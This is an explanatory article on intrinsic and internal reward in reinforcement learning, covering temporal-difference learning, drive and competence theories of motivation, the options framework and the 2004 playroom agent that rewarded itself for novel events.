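# Intrinsic and internal reward: how agents that generate their own reward were proposed, designed and compared with human motivation

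## Reward in a Markov model and motivation in psychology

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. The agent takes an action, receives a number called the reward, and over many such steps shifts toward the actions that bring larger rewards. A designer usually writes the rule that sets the reward, such as plus one for winning a game of chess or minus one for every step a robot spends in a maze.

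An animal's own nervous system generates whatever serves as its reward, for food and warmth but also for activities with no obvious benefit, like taking a latch apart. Researchers have tried for decades to give machines something similar, and artificial curiosity in reinforcement learning goes back to at least 1991. In 2004 a group of researchers revised the standard picture of the agent so that reward came from an "internal environment" inside the organism. This change did not settle what such a reward should be for, or how much it has in common with human motivation. The subject draws on two fields with separate vocabularies, the mathematics of sequential decisions and the experimental psychology of motivation.

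### States, values and prediction errors

The mathematics starts from the Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of a set of states (the situations the agent can be in), a set of actions, the probability p(s′ | s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward function r(s, a, s′) that assigns a number to each such transition. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the current state and action, so the state has to include every fact about the past that still makes a difference. For example, if a robot's battery charge or an animal's hunger affects what it can do next, the state has to include it.

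A policy, π(a | s), is the agent's rule for acting: the probability that it picks each action in each state. The agent looks for a policy that brings a lot of reward over the long run, and the usual measure of the long run is the discounted return from time t onward:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

Here R is the reward at each step and γ, the discount rate, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 counts as 1 if it comes on the next step, 0.9 if it comes a step later and 0.81 a step after that. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts.

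The value of a state is the return the agent can expect if it starts there and follows its policy:

v(s) = E[Gₜ | Sₜ = s] = E[Rₜ₊₁ + γv(Sₜ₊₁) | Sₜ = s]

E stands for the average over possible futures. The discussion below mostly uses the right-hand form, in which the value of a state is the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The agent does not know these true values, so it keeps an estimate of them, V, called its value function, and corrects V from experience.

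It could wait until everything has played out and then compare the estimate with the actual return. Temporal-difference (TD) learning is quicker. The textbook chapter *Temporal-Difference Learning* illustrates it with a commuter who leaves the office expecting a 30-minute drive. After 25 minutes in a traffic jam she expects another 25. She does not have to get home to know that 30 was too low; her later estimate is already good enough to correct the earlier one. The TD error measures the size of the correction:

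δₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γV(Sₜ₊₁) − V(Sₜ)

That is the gap between what the agent now expects, counting the reward it has just received, and what it expected a step ago. The update moves the old estimate some fraction α of the way:

V(Sₜ) ← V(Sₜ) + αδₜ

Richard Sutton gave the first formal results on methods of this kind in 1988.

A small example shows what the rule does. A light comes on at unpredictable times, and one step later food arrives, worth a reward of 1, which ends the trial. Take α = 0.5 and γ = 0.9, and start the light's value at zero. The waiting period before the light keeps a value of about zero throughout, since most moments of waiting lead to nothing. On the first trial the food is a complete surprise, the TD error is 1 + 0 − 0 = 1, and the light's value rises to 0.5. On the second trial the light's arrival already produces an error of 0.9 × 0.5 − 0 = 0.45, and the food is only half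 a surprise. Rounded to two decimals, five trials run like this:

| Trial | TD error when the light comes on | TD error when food comes | Value of the light afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.45 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 0.25 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.94 |
| 5 | 0.84 | 0.06 | 0.97 |

The error moves from the food to the light. If the experimenter then withholds the food, the error when it was due is 0 − 0.97 = −0.97, and the light's value drops to 0.48. After four trials in a row without food, the value is 0.06.

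Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, compared the TD error with recordings from dopamine neurons in monkeys, following a proposal by Montague et al. (1996). Before training, the neurons fired when the monkey received a drop of juice. After training, they fired at the light that predicted the juice and no longer at the juice itself. If no juice came, their firing fell below its resting rate at the time the juice was due. On this interpretation, the neurons signal an error in the prediction of reward, not reward itself.

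The light's new value can itself train behaviour. Suppose a bell starts to sound one step before the light. On the first such trial, the bell's TD error is 0.9 × 0.97, or about 0.87, although food has never followed the bell directly. An action that switched on the light would get the same boost. This is how a program can learn that an early move in backgammon was good long before it wins the game. Psychologists had known the phenomenon in animals for decades as secondary reinforcement.

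Barto, who developed TD methods with Sutton in the early 1980s, points out that reinforcement learning theory takes the reward signal as given. In *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning* (2012), he explains that the theory needs only a bounded function that assigns a number to each state or move between states. He regards this as a strength because it let the theory develop without assumptions about where rewards come from, but he concedes that it sidesteps much of what one would call motivation in an animal.

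### Hull's drives

Psychology's most influential account of where reward comes from was Clark Hull's drive theory, published between 1943 and 1952. Hull held that a lack of food or water, or the presence of pain, creates a primary drive, which energises the animal until some action reduces the deficit. That reduction is the reward, and the animal tends to repeat whatever it did just before. Anything else becomes rewarding by association. A neutral stimulus that regularly comes before relief becomes a secondary reinforcer, as the light did in the example above, and can then make another stimulus rewarding in the same way. Hull modelled the theory on homeostasis, the process by which the body keeps temperature, blood sugar and the like nearly constant by counteracting disturbances.

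Hull's scheme fits the MDP almost term for term. Drive reduction supplies the reward function, and secondary reinforcement corresponds to the value function. Engineers have often applied this correspondence literally, designing robots that monitor their fuel and temperature and receive reward for correcting them. Later literature calls this homeostatic reward.

There was good evidence that bodily state matters in roughly the way Hull supposed. Barto describes a 1971 experiment by Mollenauer in which rats learned to run down an alley for food. Rats trained hungry ran faster than rats trained well fed. A third group trained hungry but ate before the test, and these rats slowed down at once, so hunger was not merely improving learning. It acted on behaviour directly, whereas the light in the example lost its stored value only over several trials without food. To accommodate this, Barto splits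 the state of the MDP into an internal part and an external part, so that reward can depend on both.

Some of the evidence against Hull's claim that all behaviour traces back to such needs came from eating itself. Animals eagerly eat food that corrects no obvious deficit, prefer some foods to others even when they are not hungry, and have taste preferences from early infancy. In 1954 James Olds and Peter Milner found that rats will work hard for electrical stimulation of the brain, which relieves no bodily need.

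Exploration was even harder to fit in. Under certain conditions a hungry rat will explore an unfamiliar space before it eats, and rats will cross an electrified grid to reach somewhere new. Monkeys will press a bar for a chance to look out of a window. In 1950 Harry Harlow reported that rhesus monkeys would work for hours on mechanical puzzles without food or any other reward, and in a study with Margaret Harlow and Donald Meyer the monkeys learned to undo a complicated set of latches without error. He attributed this to a manipulation drive. Edward Deci and Richard Ryan, the psychologists who later built self-determination theory, credit Harlow with the first use of the term "intrinsic motivation". Barto relies mainly on their 1985 book for the psychological findings, as does *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, so the computer scientists' account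 of this psychology comes largely through one sympathetic source.

### Why exploration is not a learned reward

A follower of Hull could reply that exploring sometimes leads to food or a way out of danger, so an animal that has experienced this often enough should come to find exploration rewarding by association. The monkey at the latch would then be no different from the rat that likes the light. The TD mathematics is consistent with this explanation, since an agent whose only reward was food would come to value a doorway that usually led to food.

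Two findings count against this explanation. The first is that children explore very soon after birth, before they could have had the many pairings of exploring and relief that the explanation needs. Daniel Berlyne, a psychologist who studied curiosity, thought that the more people learned about how early exploration appears, the less it looked like a derivative of hunger, thirst or fear. On its own this argument is only suggestive, because caregivers feed and comfort infants from their first hours, so some pairing is possible even then.

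The other finding is that exploration does not extinguish. A secondary reinforcer needs fresh pairings with the primary reward. Without them, the animal loses interest in the cue, just as the light's value fell from 0.97 to 0.06 in four trials. The chance to explore stays rewarding without such pairings, and it can serve as the reward that trains some other behaviour. In the laboratory, the effect held up even when exploration led to no primary reward. This counts against a reply that a defender of drive theory could make, which is that exploration in the wild sometimes leads to primary reward and so keeps its value.

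Singh and colleagues still consider exploration useful for survival, since a cautious explorer forages better and knows where to run, and evolution presumably favoured curious animals for that reason. The dispute was about whether an individual animal learns to like exploring because exploring has benefited it, or likes exploring from the start. Singh and colleagues judge that most of the evidence supports the second view, and the extinction results in particular are hard to interpret any other way.

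### From a longer list of drives to competence

The simplest way to repair Hull's theory was to add drives for curiosity, manipulation and activity (animals will learn a task in order to run in a wheel). Robert White, in a 1959 paper on the concept of competence, argued that these additions would stretch the idea of a drive beyond recognition. An urge to explore doesn't come from a deficit in the tissues, and it fades gradually instead of ending with an act comparable to eating. The most awkward problem is that an animal seeking novelty seems to be raising its exploratory drive and finding that rewarding, whereas Hull's theory required reward to come from reducing a drive. If low exploratory drive is boredom, Hull's theory implies that the reward for exploring is boredom.

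White proposed grouping these urges together and contrasting them with the homeostatic ones. He thought they all build competence, an organism's capacity to deal effectively with its surroundings. He called the motive "effectance" and said it occupies an animal's spare time between bodily crises. He thought Hull's theory was incomplete, but did not dispute its account of hunger.

White's proposal directly inspired some of the artificial agents. Barto credits it with shaping his group's approach, in which an agent that has learned a broad set of reusable skills, without a particular problem in mind, can solve later problems by combining them instead of starting from single movements each time. He contrasts this with Jürgen Schmidhuber's position that intrinsic motivation serves to improve the agent's predictive model of the world. For Barto, prediction matters because it helps with control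 (we cannot change the weather, but with a forecast we know to take an umbrella). He acknowledges that the disagreement remains open.

The concept of competence does little to predict which particular thing an animal will find interesting at a given moment, which a programmer has to specify. Berlyne came closest to specifying it with his list of properties, which were novelty, surprise, incongruity and complexity. He also proposed that interest peaks when a thing resembles something familiar but is not quite the same, and that animals are bored by very familiar things and repelled by very strange ones.

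A 1957 experiment by Dember, Earl and Paradise gives the idea some support. They put rats in a figure-eight runway. One loop had horizontal stripes on its walls, which look much the same to a moving rat, and the other had vertical stripes, which flicker past. Rats that at first preferred the horizontal loop later spent most of their time in the vertical one, while rats that began by preferring the vertical loop rarely switched. When the experimenters used plain walls as the simple option and horizontal stripes as the complex one, the rats shifted toward the horizontal stripes, so the direction of the stripes did not explain the result. Dember and Earl inferred that experience makes a stimulus simpler to the animal, so its preference keeps moving toward slightly greater complexity. In several later designs for artificial curiosity, the agent's preference also moves toward greater complexity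 as it learns.

The word "surprise" also fits the TD error. An agent that learns from food alone is "surprised" whenever it gets more or less food than it predicted, and it uses the discrepancy to correct its values, but it does not seek such discrepancies. Barto distinguishes this from Berlyne's claim that surprise engages the animal's motivation. To build Berlyne's claim into an agent, a designer would have to include some measure of surprise in the reward function, as part of R. The TD error would still correct the agent's predictions, but the predicted reward would now include surprise.

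The framework is compatible with both Hull's and White's views. Reward can stand for the reduction of a deficit or the discovery of something new, and the learning algorithm runs the same way on either. Barto still distinguishes a reinforcement learner from a homeostatic system. He compares the homeostatic system to someone searching for a particular web site, who stops on finding it, and the reinforcement learner to someone searching for the best-tasting wine, who in principle never has a reason to stop.

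### Internal, intrinsic and primary

Three pairs of terms run through the literature on this subject, and writers regularly mistake one for another.

Whether a reward is internal or external depends on where it is computed. In the usual diagram of reinforcement learning, reward comes from the environment, where a component called the critic scores the agent's behaviour. (An "adaptive critic" is a different component, inside the agent, that learns values.) Barto argues that in an animal the critic is part of the nervous system. On this view, the learning agent is one component of the organism, and its environment has two parts, the external world and an internal environment of bodily states, memories and the critic. Reward is internal if the internal environment generates it. The reward from a pat on the head is therefore as internal as the reward from a pleasant memory, because the pat is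 only an event until some circuit turns it into a reward signal. For this reason, several of these researchers hold that all of an animal's reward is internal.

Reward is called extrinsic or intrinsic according to what it is for. Extrinsic reward defines a specific task or outcome, such as food at the end of an alley or a win at chess. Intrinsic reward is for an activity like exploring or mastering something, whatever the task. In the lecture slides *Intrinsically Motivated RL*, extrinsic reward is problem-specific and intrinsic reward is problem-independent. The slides also contain the line "All reward is intrinsic" beside a diagram showing that all reward is internal, which shows how easily the two words are confused. Singh and colleagues note that the intrinsic/extrinsic distinction cannot be the same as the internal/external one, because the value of food depends on satiety, which is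 inside the animal, and a monkey's interest in a puzzle depends on the puzzle, which is outside it.

A primary reward is rewarding from the start because evolution or a designer made it so, while a secondary reward becomes rewarding during the agent's life by predicting a primary one. In an MDP, primary rewards belong to the reward function and secondary rewards to the value function. Singh and colleagues treat intrinsic rewards as primary, built in alongside food. They cite the evidence on early appearance and extinction to reject the older view, which Hull's theory would require, that extrinsic rewards are primary and intrinsic rewards secondary.

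Harlow's monkey illustrates all three distinctions. Its reward for working the latch is internal because its brain generates the signal, intrinsic because working the latch brings no further reward, and primary if the extinction results generalise to manipulation. A raisin would give it an internal, extrinsic and primary reward. The rustle of the raisin packet is a secondary reward that predicts an extrinsic one. The sight of the experimenter carrying in the puzzle could also become a secondary reward, because it predicts the intrinsic pleasure of taking the puzzle apart.

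## Options: skills as units of action (1999)

Harlow's monkeys learned to undo the latches on their puzzles and could do so again the next time. White's notion of competence depends on such skills, but an ordinary MDP does not represent them. Its agent chooses one action per time step, and the mathematics has no term for "undo the latch" or "go to the door". To build competence, an agent needed a way to choose, value and plan with a whole course of behaviour as if it were a single action.

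In *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) introduced the option, a construct for treating a skill as a unit of action. They wanted to change the MDP as little as possible to allow this, and they acknowledge that much of the underlying theory came from earlier work. Singh later co-wrote the 2004 paper on the first agent with an internal environment, and that paper uses options throughout.

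### A rule for acting, with a start and an end

An option consists of:

- a policy π, which picks the agent's actions while the option is running;
- an initiation set I, the states in which the agent may start the option;
- a termination condition β, which gives, for each state, the probability that the option stops there.

For an option called "open the door", the policy covers reaching for the knob, grasping it and turning it. The initiation set contains the states in which there is a door to open, and β equals 1 once the door is open.

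The policy takes in the current state at every step, so an option is a closed-loop rule rather than a fixed sequence of actions. If the robot's hand slips off the knob, the policy moves it back, whereas a fixed sequence would continue with the turning motion. Sutton and colleagues tested options in a grid of four rooms, where each move works with probability 2/3 and otherwise goes in one of the other three directions. A fixed list of ten moves has a less than 2% chance, (2/3)¹⁰, of going exactly to plan there, but an option that heads for a doorway corrects for each slip on the next step.

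Ordinary actions also count as options that always stop after one step, so the agent can choose from a single set that includes both individual actions and longer skills. An option's policy can also select other options, so an agent can build complicated skills out of simpler ones.

### From Markov to semi-Markov

If the agent lets each option run until it stops, the current state and the chosen option determine the probabilities of where the option will stop, how long it will take and how much reward it will collect. The process is therefore still Markov at the moments when the agent chooses an option. Between those moments, the current state alone is not enough to predict what the agent will do next. For example, a robot holding a cup just above a table may be picking it up or putting it down, and its next movement depends on which option it is running.

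A semi-Markov decision process (SMDP) is a decision process whose actions take varying amounts of time. The first theorem in the 1999 paper is that any MDP, together with any set of options that the agent runs to completion, forms an SMDP. This result is useful because mathematicians had already worked out how to plan and learn in SMDPs.

The recursive equation for a state's value in an ordinary MDP is a Bellman equation. With options, the next decision may be k steps away, and the equation for the best available choice becomes:

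V(s) = max over options o of E[R + γᵏV(s′)]

Here s′ is the state where the option stops, k is the number of steps it took, and R is the reward collected on the way, discounted step by step. If every option lasts one step, then k = 1 and this reduces to the ordinary equation.

The learning rule changes in the same way. Let Q(s, o) be the agent's estimate of the return from starting option o in state s. When the option stops, the agent updates the estimate:

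Q(s, o) ← Q(s, o) + α[R + γᵏ max Q(s′, o′) − Q(s, o)]

The maximum runs over the options o′ that the agent could start next. The bracket is a TD error, stretched over k steps.

### Option models

To plan with an option, the agent has to predict what will happen if it starts one. An option model contains two predictions. One is r(s, o), the discounted reward that the agent should expect to collect before the option stops. The other covers where the option stops, with the delay built in:

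m(s′ | s, o) = Σₖ γᵏ × Pr(o stops in s′ after k steps)

For example, take an option that reaches a doorway in exactly four steps, with γ = 0.9 and a reward of −1 per step. The reward part is −(1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729) = −3.439, and m for the doorway is 0.9⁴, or about 0.656. If the option took four steps half the time and six steps the other half, m would be the average of 0.656 and 0.531, about 0.594. That is slightly more than 0.9⁵, so the average duration is not quite enough to determine m.

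With a model, the Bellman equation becomes:

V(s) = max over options o of [r(s, o) + Σ m(s′ | s, o)V(s′)]

The number k no longer appears because m already accounts for it, so a planner can compare a single move with a twenty-step skill without treating either one differently.

In *Intrinsically Motivated Learning of Hierarchical Collections of Skills*, Barto, Singh and Chentanez emphasise that an option model is knowledge about the agent's own behaviour. It predicts what will probably follow if the agent starts a given skill in a given situation. The 2004 playroom agent got its intrinsic reward from errors in such predictions.

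### Planning through a doorway

The saving is easiest to see in an example grid where moves always work. The agent starts four steps from a doorway, and the doorway is six steps from a goal with a fixed value of 1. There is no other reward, and γ is 0.9. One option takes the agent to the doorway, and another takes it from there to the goal.

The doorway has a value of 0.9⁶ × 1 = 0.531, and the starting cell has a value of 0.9⁴ × 0.531 = 0.349. Ten single steps also give 0.9¹⁰ = 0.349, so discounting a k-step option by γᵏ gives the same value as discounting each step separately.

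Planning with single steps and planning with options differ in how much computation they take. Value iteration, a standard planning method, starts with a value of zero everywhere except the goal. It then sweeps repeatedly through all the states, recalculating each value from the results of the previous sweep. With single steps, value spreads outward by one cell per sweep. With options, it jumps from the end of an option to every state where the option can start.

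| Sweep | Doorway, single steps | Starting cell, single steps | Doorway, options | Starting cell, options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.531 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.531 | 0.349 |
| 6 | 0.531 | 0 | 0.531 | 0.349 |
| 10 | 0.531 | 0.349 | 0.531 | 0.349 |

Sutton and colleagues found the same pattern in their four rooms, where moves are unreliable. They supplied eight options, two per room, with one leading to each exit. When the goal was a doorway, planning with these options found the best plan from every cell in two sweeps. Each sweep also took less computation, since the planner considered two options in a cell instead of four moves.

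They concede that this case favors the method, because the goal was where an option stops. When they put the goal in the middle of a room, the doorway options alone could not solve the problem, since none stops there. When they added the single moves back, value spread cell by cell for two sweeps, reached a doorway, and then spread room by room. By the fourth sweep, the values were close to correct everywhere.

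But adding options can also slow value iteration down if the starting values are too high, as Hauskrecht and others showed in 1998. And an agent that uses only its options may settle for a poor route. In another of the 1999 experiments, the agent crossed an open area using options that each led to one of seven landmarks. Its best route from landmark to landmark took 600 steps, while the shortest route in small single steps took 425.

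The agent can avoid much of that loss if it is allowed to abandon an option partway. At each step it compares the value of continuing with the value of choosing again, and switches if choosing again is worth more. Sutton and colleagues prove that switching by this rule never lowers the value of any state. In the landmark task, the agent took a shorter route and arrived in 474 steps. This required almost no extra computation because the agent had already calculated the values it compared.

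### One stream of experience, many skills

The update for Q(s, o) has a drawback for an agent meant to acquire many skills. An option that runs for twenty steps produces one update, when it stops, and that update applies only to that option. An agent with fifty skills would therefore have to practise each one separately.

Intra-option learning gets around this by using the individual actions that each option would choose. Suppose the agent moves right, from a cell four steps from a doorway to a cell three steps from it. If the doorway option would also have chosen "right" in that cell, the agent can learn from the move as a valid sample of that option, even if it moved at random or in the middle of a different skill. It can use the same move to update every other option that would have chosen it.

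For an option model, the agent nudges m(x | s, o), its discounted prediction of stopping in state x, toward a target that depends on the next state s′:

- γ, if the option stops in s′ and s′ is x;
- 0, if the option stops in s′ and s′ is some other state;
- γ × m(x | s′, o), if the option carries on.

In the doorway case, if the agent's estimate for the cell three steps away is correct at 0.729, the target for the cell four steps away is 0.9 × 0.729 = 0.656. This is temporal-difference learning again, with arrival at the doorway in place of reward, so the agent can improve its estimates without reaching the doorway.

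In the four rooms, intra-option learning produced accurate models of the eight doorway options considerably faster than methods that wait for each option to finish. In another test, the agent learned the values of all the doorway options by making random single moves, without ever selecting an option. Sutton and colleagues prove that these values converge to the correct ones if the options' policies are deterministic and the agent keeps trying every action in every state indefinitely. The second condition is realistic in a small grid but almost nowhere else. The method also needs options whose behaviour depends only on the current state, which excludes an option that stops after a time limit, unless the state includes a clock.

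### The reward that belongs to an option

The policies of the doorway options described so far were written by hand. To learn such a policy, an agent needs some measure of how well the option is doing, and the task's own reward may not help. Sutton and colleagues therefore gave each option a subgoal, which assigns a number to each state where the option may stop. For one doorway option, they assigned 1 to the intended doorway and 0 to the other exit. Using ordinary Q-learning (a TD method that learns the value of each action in each state), an agent that wandered at random learned to reach the doorways, although the task reward was zero throughout.

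*Discovering Temporal Structure* (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025), a survey of this field, calls such a signal an option reward and distinguishes it from the environment's reward because it belongs to the agent. An agent with fifty options can have fifty of these rewards, each training a different skill from the same experience. This is close to what a theory of intrinsic motivation needs, but a person had to pick the numbers and know in advance that doorways were worth reaching. Sutton and colleagues assumed that the subgoals were given and listed their origin as an open problem.

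Singh and colleagues point out that in most research with options, the designer had to specify each option's initiation set, its termination condition and the reward used to train it. An agent can get better at the skills the designer specified but cannot add new ones, and this limitation mattered for the work of 2004.

### Finding options automatically

Some researchers were already trying to automate the choice. In 2001 Amy McGovern and Barto compared an agent's successful and failed attempts at a task, looking for states that appeared only in the successes. A doorway on the only route to the goal is an example. Another method, Q-Cut (2002), treats states as points on a network and finds the weakest links between a start and a goal.

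Singh and colleagues objected that most of these methods extract options from attempts at one particular problem. As Klissarov and colleagues note, a doorway found this way is still useful for other goals in the next room, so the skills need not be narrow. But McGovern and Barto's method has nothing to compare until the agent has reached the goal several times, so it doesn't help when the hard part is reaching the goal once.

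Recent methods can discover options without a task. Lintunen and Machado (2026), in *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, describe Wayfarer, an agent that learns from screen images. It learns features that change slowly over time, staying roughly constant within one region of a game and shifting when the agent enters another. Each feature yields two options, one rewarded for raising its value and one for lowering it. An option could collect reward just by watching a slowly changing countdown timer, so the agent learns its features from aspects of the screen that its actions affect. Lintunen and Machado report the best results so far on ten difficult games among agents trained on a single stream of experience, with the largest gains in games that demand long exploration, such as *Montezuma's Revenge*. They had not yet released their code, and they say options in practice are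 still often given rather than discovered.

Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, found skills inside neural networks trained to predict the next action of expert agents. The experts moved through a series of coloured locations, which were not labelled as goals. A second network learned to steer the first one's internal activity. It kept its steering the same until the agent reached a location, then changed it. Reinforcement learning over these longer units of action solved tasks with rare rewards where ordinary fine-tuning failed, both in a grid and with a simulated four-legged robot. The method learns when each skill should stop, but it needs examples of expert behaviour.

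Another approach rewards an agent for making its skills differ from one another. This requires a definition of difference, which *VendiRL* (Lintunen, 2025) leaves to the user, along with the number of skills. In a simple two-dimensional space, one measure of similarity produced eight skills that each took the agent in a separate direction, while another produced skills that differed in how widely the agent moved. The user doesn't have to write a reward for each skill, but the choice of measure still determines what the agent learns.

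Klissarov and colleagues warn that finding a useful set of skills can also take more experience and computation than solving the original problem without them, so the effort makes most sense for an agent that will face many tasks. Barto and colleagues had such an agent in mind. The reward had to pick out good candidate skills without missing too many, but some of those it selected could be useless, because later tasks would show which were worth keeping.

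## The first agent with an internal environment (2004–2006)

With options, someone still had to decide which end points were worth reaching. In 2004 Barto, Singh and Nuttapong Chentanez published two papers on an agent that made part of this decision itself. When the agent caused certain kinds of event by accident, it created an option for each one and received reward for repeating the event until it could predict the result.

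Earlier programs had rewarded themselves for something like curiosity. Douglas Lenat's AM system searched for interesting mathematics in 1976. Singh and colleagues, who name Schmidhuber's work as the closest to their own, added a place for this kind of reward in the standard framework and a way to turn it into skills.

### Moving the critic

The 2004 papers introduced the internal environment, which contains the critic. In their diagram, the agent sends "decisions" to the internal environment, which converts them into actions on the external environment. The external environment sends sensations back to the internal environment, which passes states and the critic's rewards to the agent. A shaded box labeled "organism" surrounds the agent and its internal environment.

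The mathematics stays the same. Barto and colleagues describe the new diagram as a refinement of the old one because it only adds structure inside the environment.

Singh and colleagues separated the agent's internal environment from its external one for a practical reason. Engineers usually write one reward rule for backgammon and a different one for the next problem. Singh and colleagues regard this as building a new motivational system for every task, whereas an animal keeps the same one from task to task. They argue that if the critic is part of the organism, it should be sophisticated enough that nobody has to redesign it for each problem.

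The diagram does not require this, since a designer could put the backgammon rule in the internal critic and the agent would learn exactly as before. The argument therefore needed an example of a critic that was both general and useful.

### A reward for novelty

Singh and colleagues modeled their agent's reward on the activity of dopamine neurons in the brain. The neurons that respond to unexpected juice also fire at new and striking sights or sounds unrelated to juice, and this response fades as the stimulus becomes familiar. They designed their agent to get reward for a noticeable event in proportion to how badly it had predicted the event.

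The analogy is loose because in the TD account a burst of dopamine signals the error δ, whereas the 2004 agent treats the novelty response as part of the reward R. Mirolli, Santucci and Baldassarre later used a simulated robot to study the idea that one dopamine signal carries prediction errors for both intrinsic and extrinsic reward (*Phasic dopamine as a prediction error of intrinsic and extrinsic reinforcements*).

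Singh and colleagues also had children's play in mind. A child finds that one of her actions reliably has an interesting result. She remembers how to do it, gets better at it with repetition, and then gets bored. An option can store how to perform the action, and an option model can store its result.

### The algorithm step by step

The agent comes with a built-in notion of which events are salient. In the 2004 experiments these were changes in the intensity of light and sound. At each time step, the agent does the following:

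1. It acts and observes the next state, s′. If no salient event has occurred, the intrinsic reward is zero.
2. If a salient event e has occurred for the first time, the agent creates an option for bringing it about. The option can start in the state just before the event, and it always stops in the state where the event occurred.
3. It computes the intrinsic reward for e from that option's model.
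4. It updates its option models by intra-option learning. If it has just moved into an option's initiation set, the state it came from joins the set, so each skill gradually becomes available from further away.
5. It updates its behaviour values, which determine what it does.
6. It updates each option's own values, which determine how it carries out that skill.
7. It picks its next action, usually the one with the highest behaviour value and occasionally a random one.

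The behaviour values, Q_B, cover single actions and options alike. For a single action, the update is:

Q_B(s, a) ← Q_B(s, a) + α[rᵉ + rⁱ + γ max Q_B(s′, a′) − Q_B(s, a)]

Here rᵉ is the extrinsic reward and rⁱ is the intrinsic reward. The agent computes an option's value by planning with the option's model.

Each option's own values have a different target. If the option stops in s′, the target is rᵉ plus γ times a fixed terminal value, which rewards the option for succeeding. If the option continues, the target is rᵉ plus γ times the highest value available to it from s′.

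Intrinsic reward never enters this second target. Surprise affects how often the agent goes to a light switch, but not how it gets there or what it does on arrival. This separation is useful because surprise fades. If the light-on skill depended on surprise, it could decay just as it became useful for something else. With a fixed terminal value, the agent keeps the skill after the light stops surprising it.

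### What the reward settles at

The intrinsic reward for a salient event is:

rⁱ = τ[1 − P(s′ | s)]

The constant τ sets the weight of intrinsic reward relative to extrinsic reward. P(s′ | s) is the option model's predicted probability, from the state s just before the event, that the option will stop in s′. A completely unpredicted event has P = 0 and produces an intrinsic reward of τ.

The reward stays above zero even when the prediction is perfect, because P, which appeared earlier as m, is a probability discounted for delay. When the option stops in s′, the model's target is γ, so P can rise no higher than γ and the reward settles at τ(1 − γ). Barto and Şimşek, in *Intrinsic Motivation For Reinforcement Learning Systems*, give the largest possible P as 1, but by their own formula an option that always succeeds in one step has a P of γ.

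Take a switch that always works, with the agent flicking it from the same state each time. On the nth occasion the reward is τ[(1 − γ) + γ(1 − α)ⁿ⁻¹]. With τ = 1, γ = 0.9 and α = 0.5, this gives:

| Time the event occurs | Prediction P beforehand | Intrinsic reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0 | 1 |
| 2nd | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 3rd | 0.675 | 0.325 |
| 5th | 0.844 | 0.156 |
| 10th | 0.898 | 0.102 |
| In the limit | 0.9 | 0.1 |

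Turning the light on and turning it off are both salient events, so an agent with its hand on the switch can collect the leftover of 0.1 at every step. The return from flicking forever is 0.1 + 0.09 + 0.081 + …, which adds up to 1, the same as the reward for one complete surprise. Moving γ closer to 1 makes the leftover smaller but gives future rewards more weight, so the sum is still τ. Singh and colleagues give no values for α, γ or τ, so it is hard to tell how much this affected their agent.

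*Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning: A Promising Framework For Developmental Robot Learning* (Stout, Konidaris and Barto, 2005) describes a follow-up simulation in which a robot had to find a light panel in a dark room, open a door and reach a charger, the only source of positive extrinsic reward. The intrinsic reward for each event fell exponentially as the robot learned to predict it, but small rewards continued for events it already predicted. The robot also received a small punishment at each time step. By the end, it reliably turned on the light, opened the door and charged itself, but it had learned that turning the light off and closing the door were not worth the effort.

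Events that stay unpredictable cause a worse problem. Suppose a button always makes a sound but leaves the room in one of two states at random. The model's prediction for each state settles around γ/2, or 0.45, so the agent keeps receiving a reward of about 0.55 for every press, over five times what it gets from a fully learned switch. The lecture slides *Intrinsically Motivated RL* acknowledge that the agent will seek unpredictable events forever. Stout and colleagues also note this flaw and suggest rewarding learning progress instead of prediction error.

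### The draft and the published algorithm

An earlier draft of the paper by Singh and colleagues has the same intrinsic reward formula and experiments, but its rules for the options' own values differ in two places.

One difference is that the draft leaves the discount factor γ off the next state's value in the target when an option continues. If there is no extrinsic reward along the way, a state twenty steps from the light switch is then worth as much as one four steps away, so the values don't favor a shorter route. The published version includes γ, and with γ = 0.9 and a terminal value of 1, the two states are worth 0.122 and 0.656.

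The other difference, which affects the paper's central claim, is that the published algorithm has an extra update for the value of using one option inside another, such as turning on the light on the way to starting the music. The draft allows options to use other options but includes no rule for learning the value of doing so. Without such a rule, an agent could learn skills but would have trouble building one from another.

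In both versions, the loop that updates the option models skips the option for the event that has just happened, which appears to be a mistake. If the program followed this step as written, the model would never record a success, P would stay at zero and the reward would never fall. The reward does fall in the reported results, so the program that Singh and colleagues ran presumably did not skip that option.

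### The playroom

The test environment was a simulated playroom on a five-by-five grid. The agent had an eye, a hand and a visual marker, and it sensed which objects were under each. It could move the eye by one square, to a random object, or to the hand or marker, and it could move the hand or marker to the eye. When the eye and hand were on the same object, the agent could use it.

The light switch turns the light on and off. Pressing a blue block starts music and pressing a red block stops it, but in the dark both blocks look grey. A kicked ball rolls in a straight line to the marker. If it hits the bell, the bell rings once and moves to a neighbouring square. A toy monkey makes a frightened sound if the bell rings while the room is dark and the music is playing.

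To make the monkey cry out, the agent has to turn the light on to find the blue block, and then turn it off again. The whole sequence takes 14 actions, but an agent with the right skills needs only four choices:

| Skill | Single actions |
|---|---|
| Turn the light on | Eye to switch, hand to eye, push switch |
| Start the music | Eye to blue block, hand to eye, press block |
| Turn the light off | Eye to switch, hand to eye, push switch |
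| Ring the bell | Eye to bell, marker to eye, eye to ball, hand to ball, kick ball |

The agent began by acting at random. It first learned to turn the light on and off, and did so many times before the reward faded. It learned to cause harder events later, the hardest being the monkey's cry. Once the agent had the simpler skills, it learned the complex ones after only a few rewarded occurrences. Singh and colleagues inspected the policies for making the monkey cry and confirmed that they used earlier skills. The agent also kept using the light switch long after the reward for doing so had faded, because the switch was a step toward other events.

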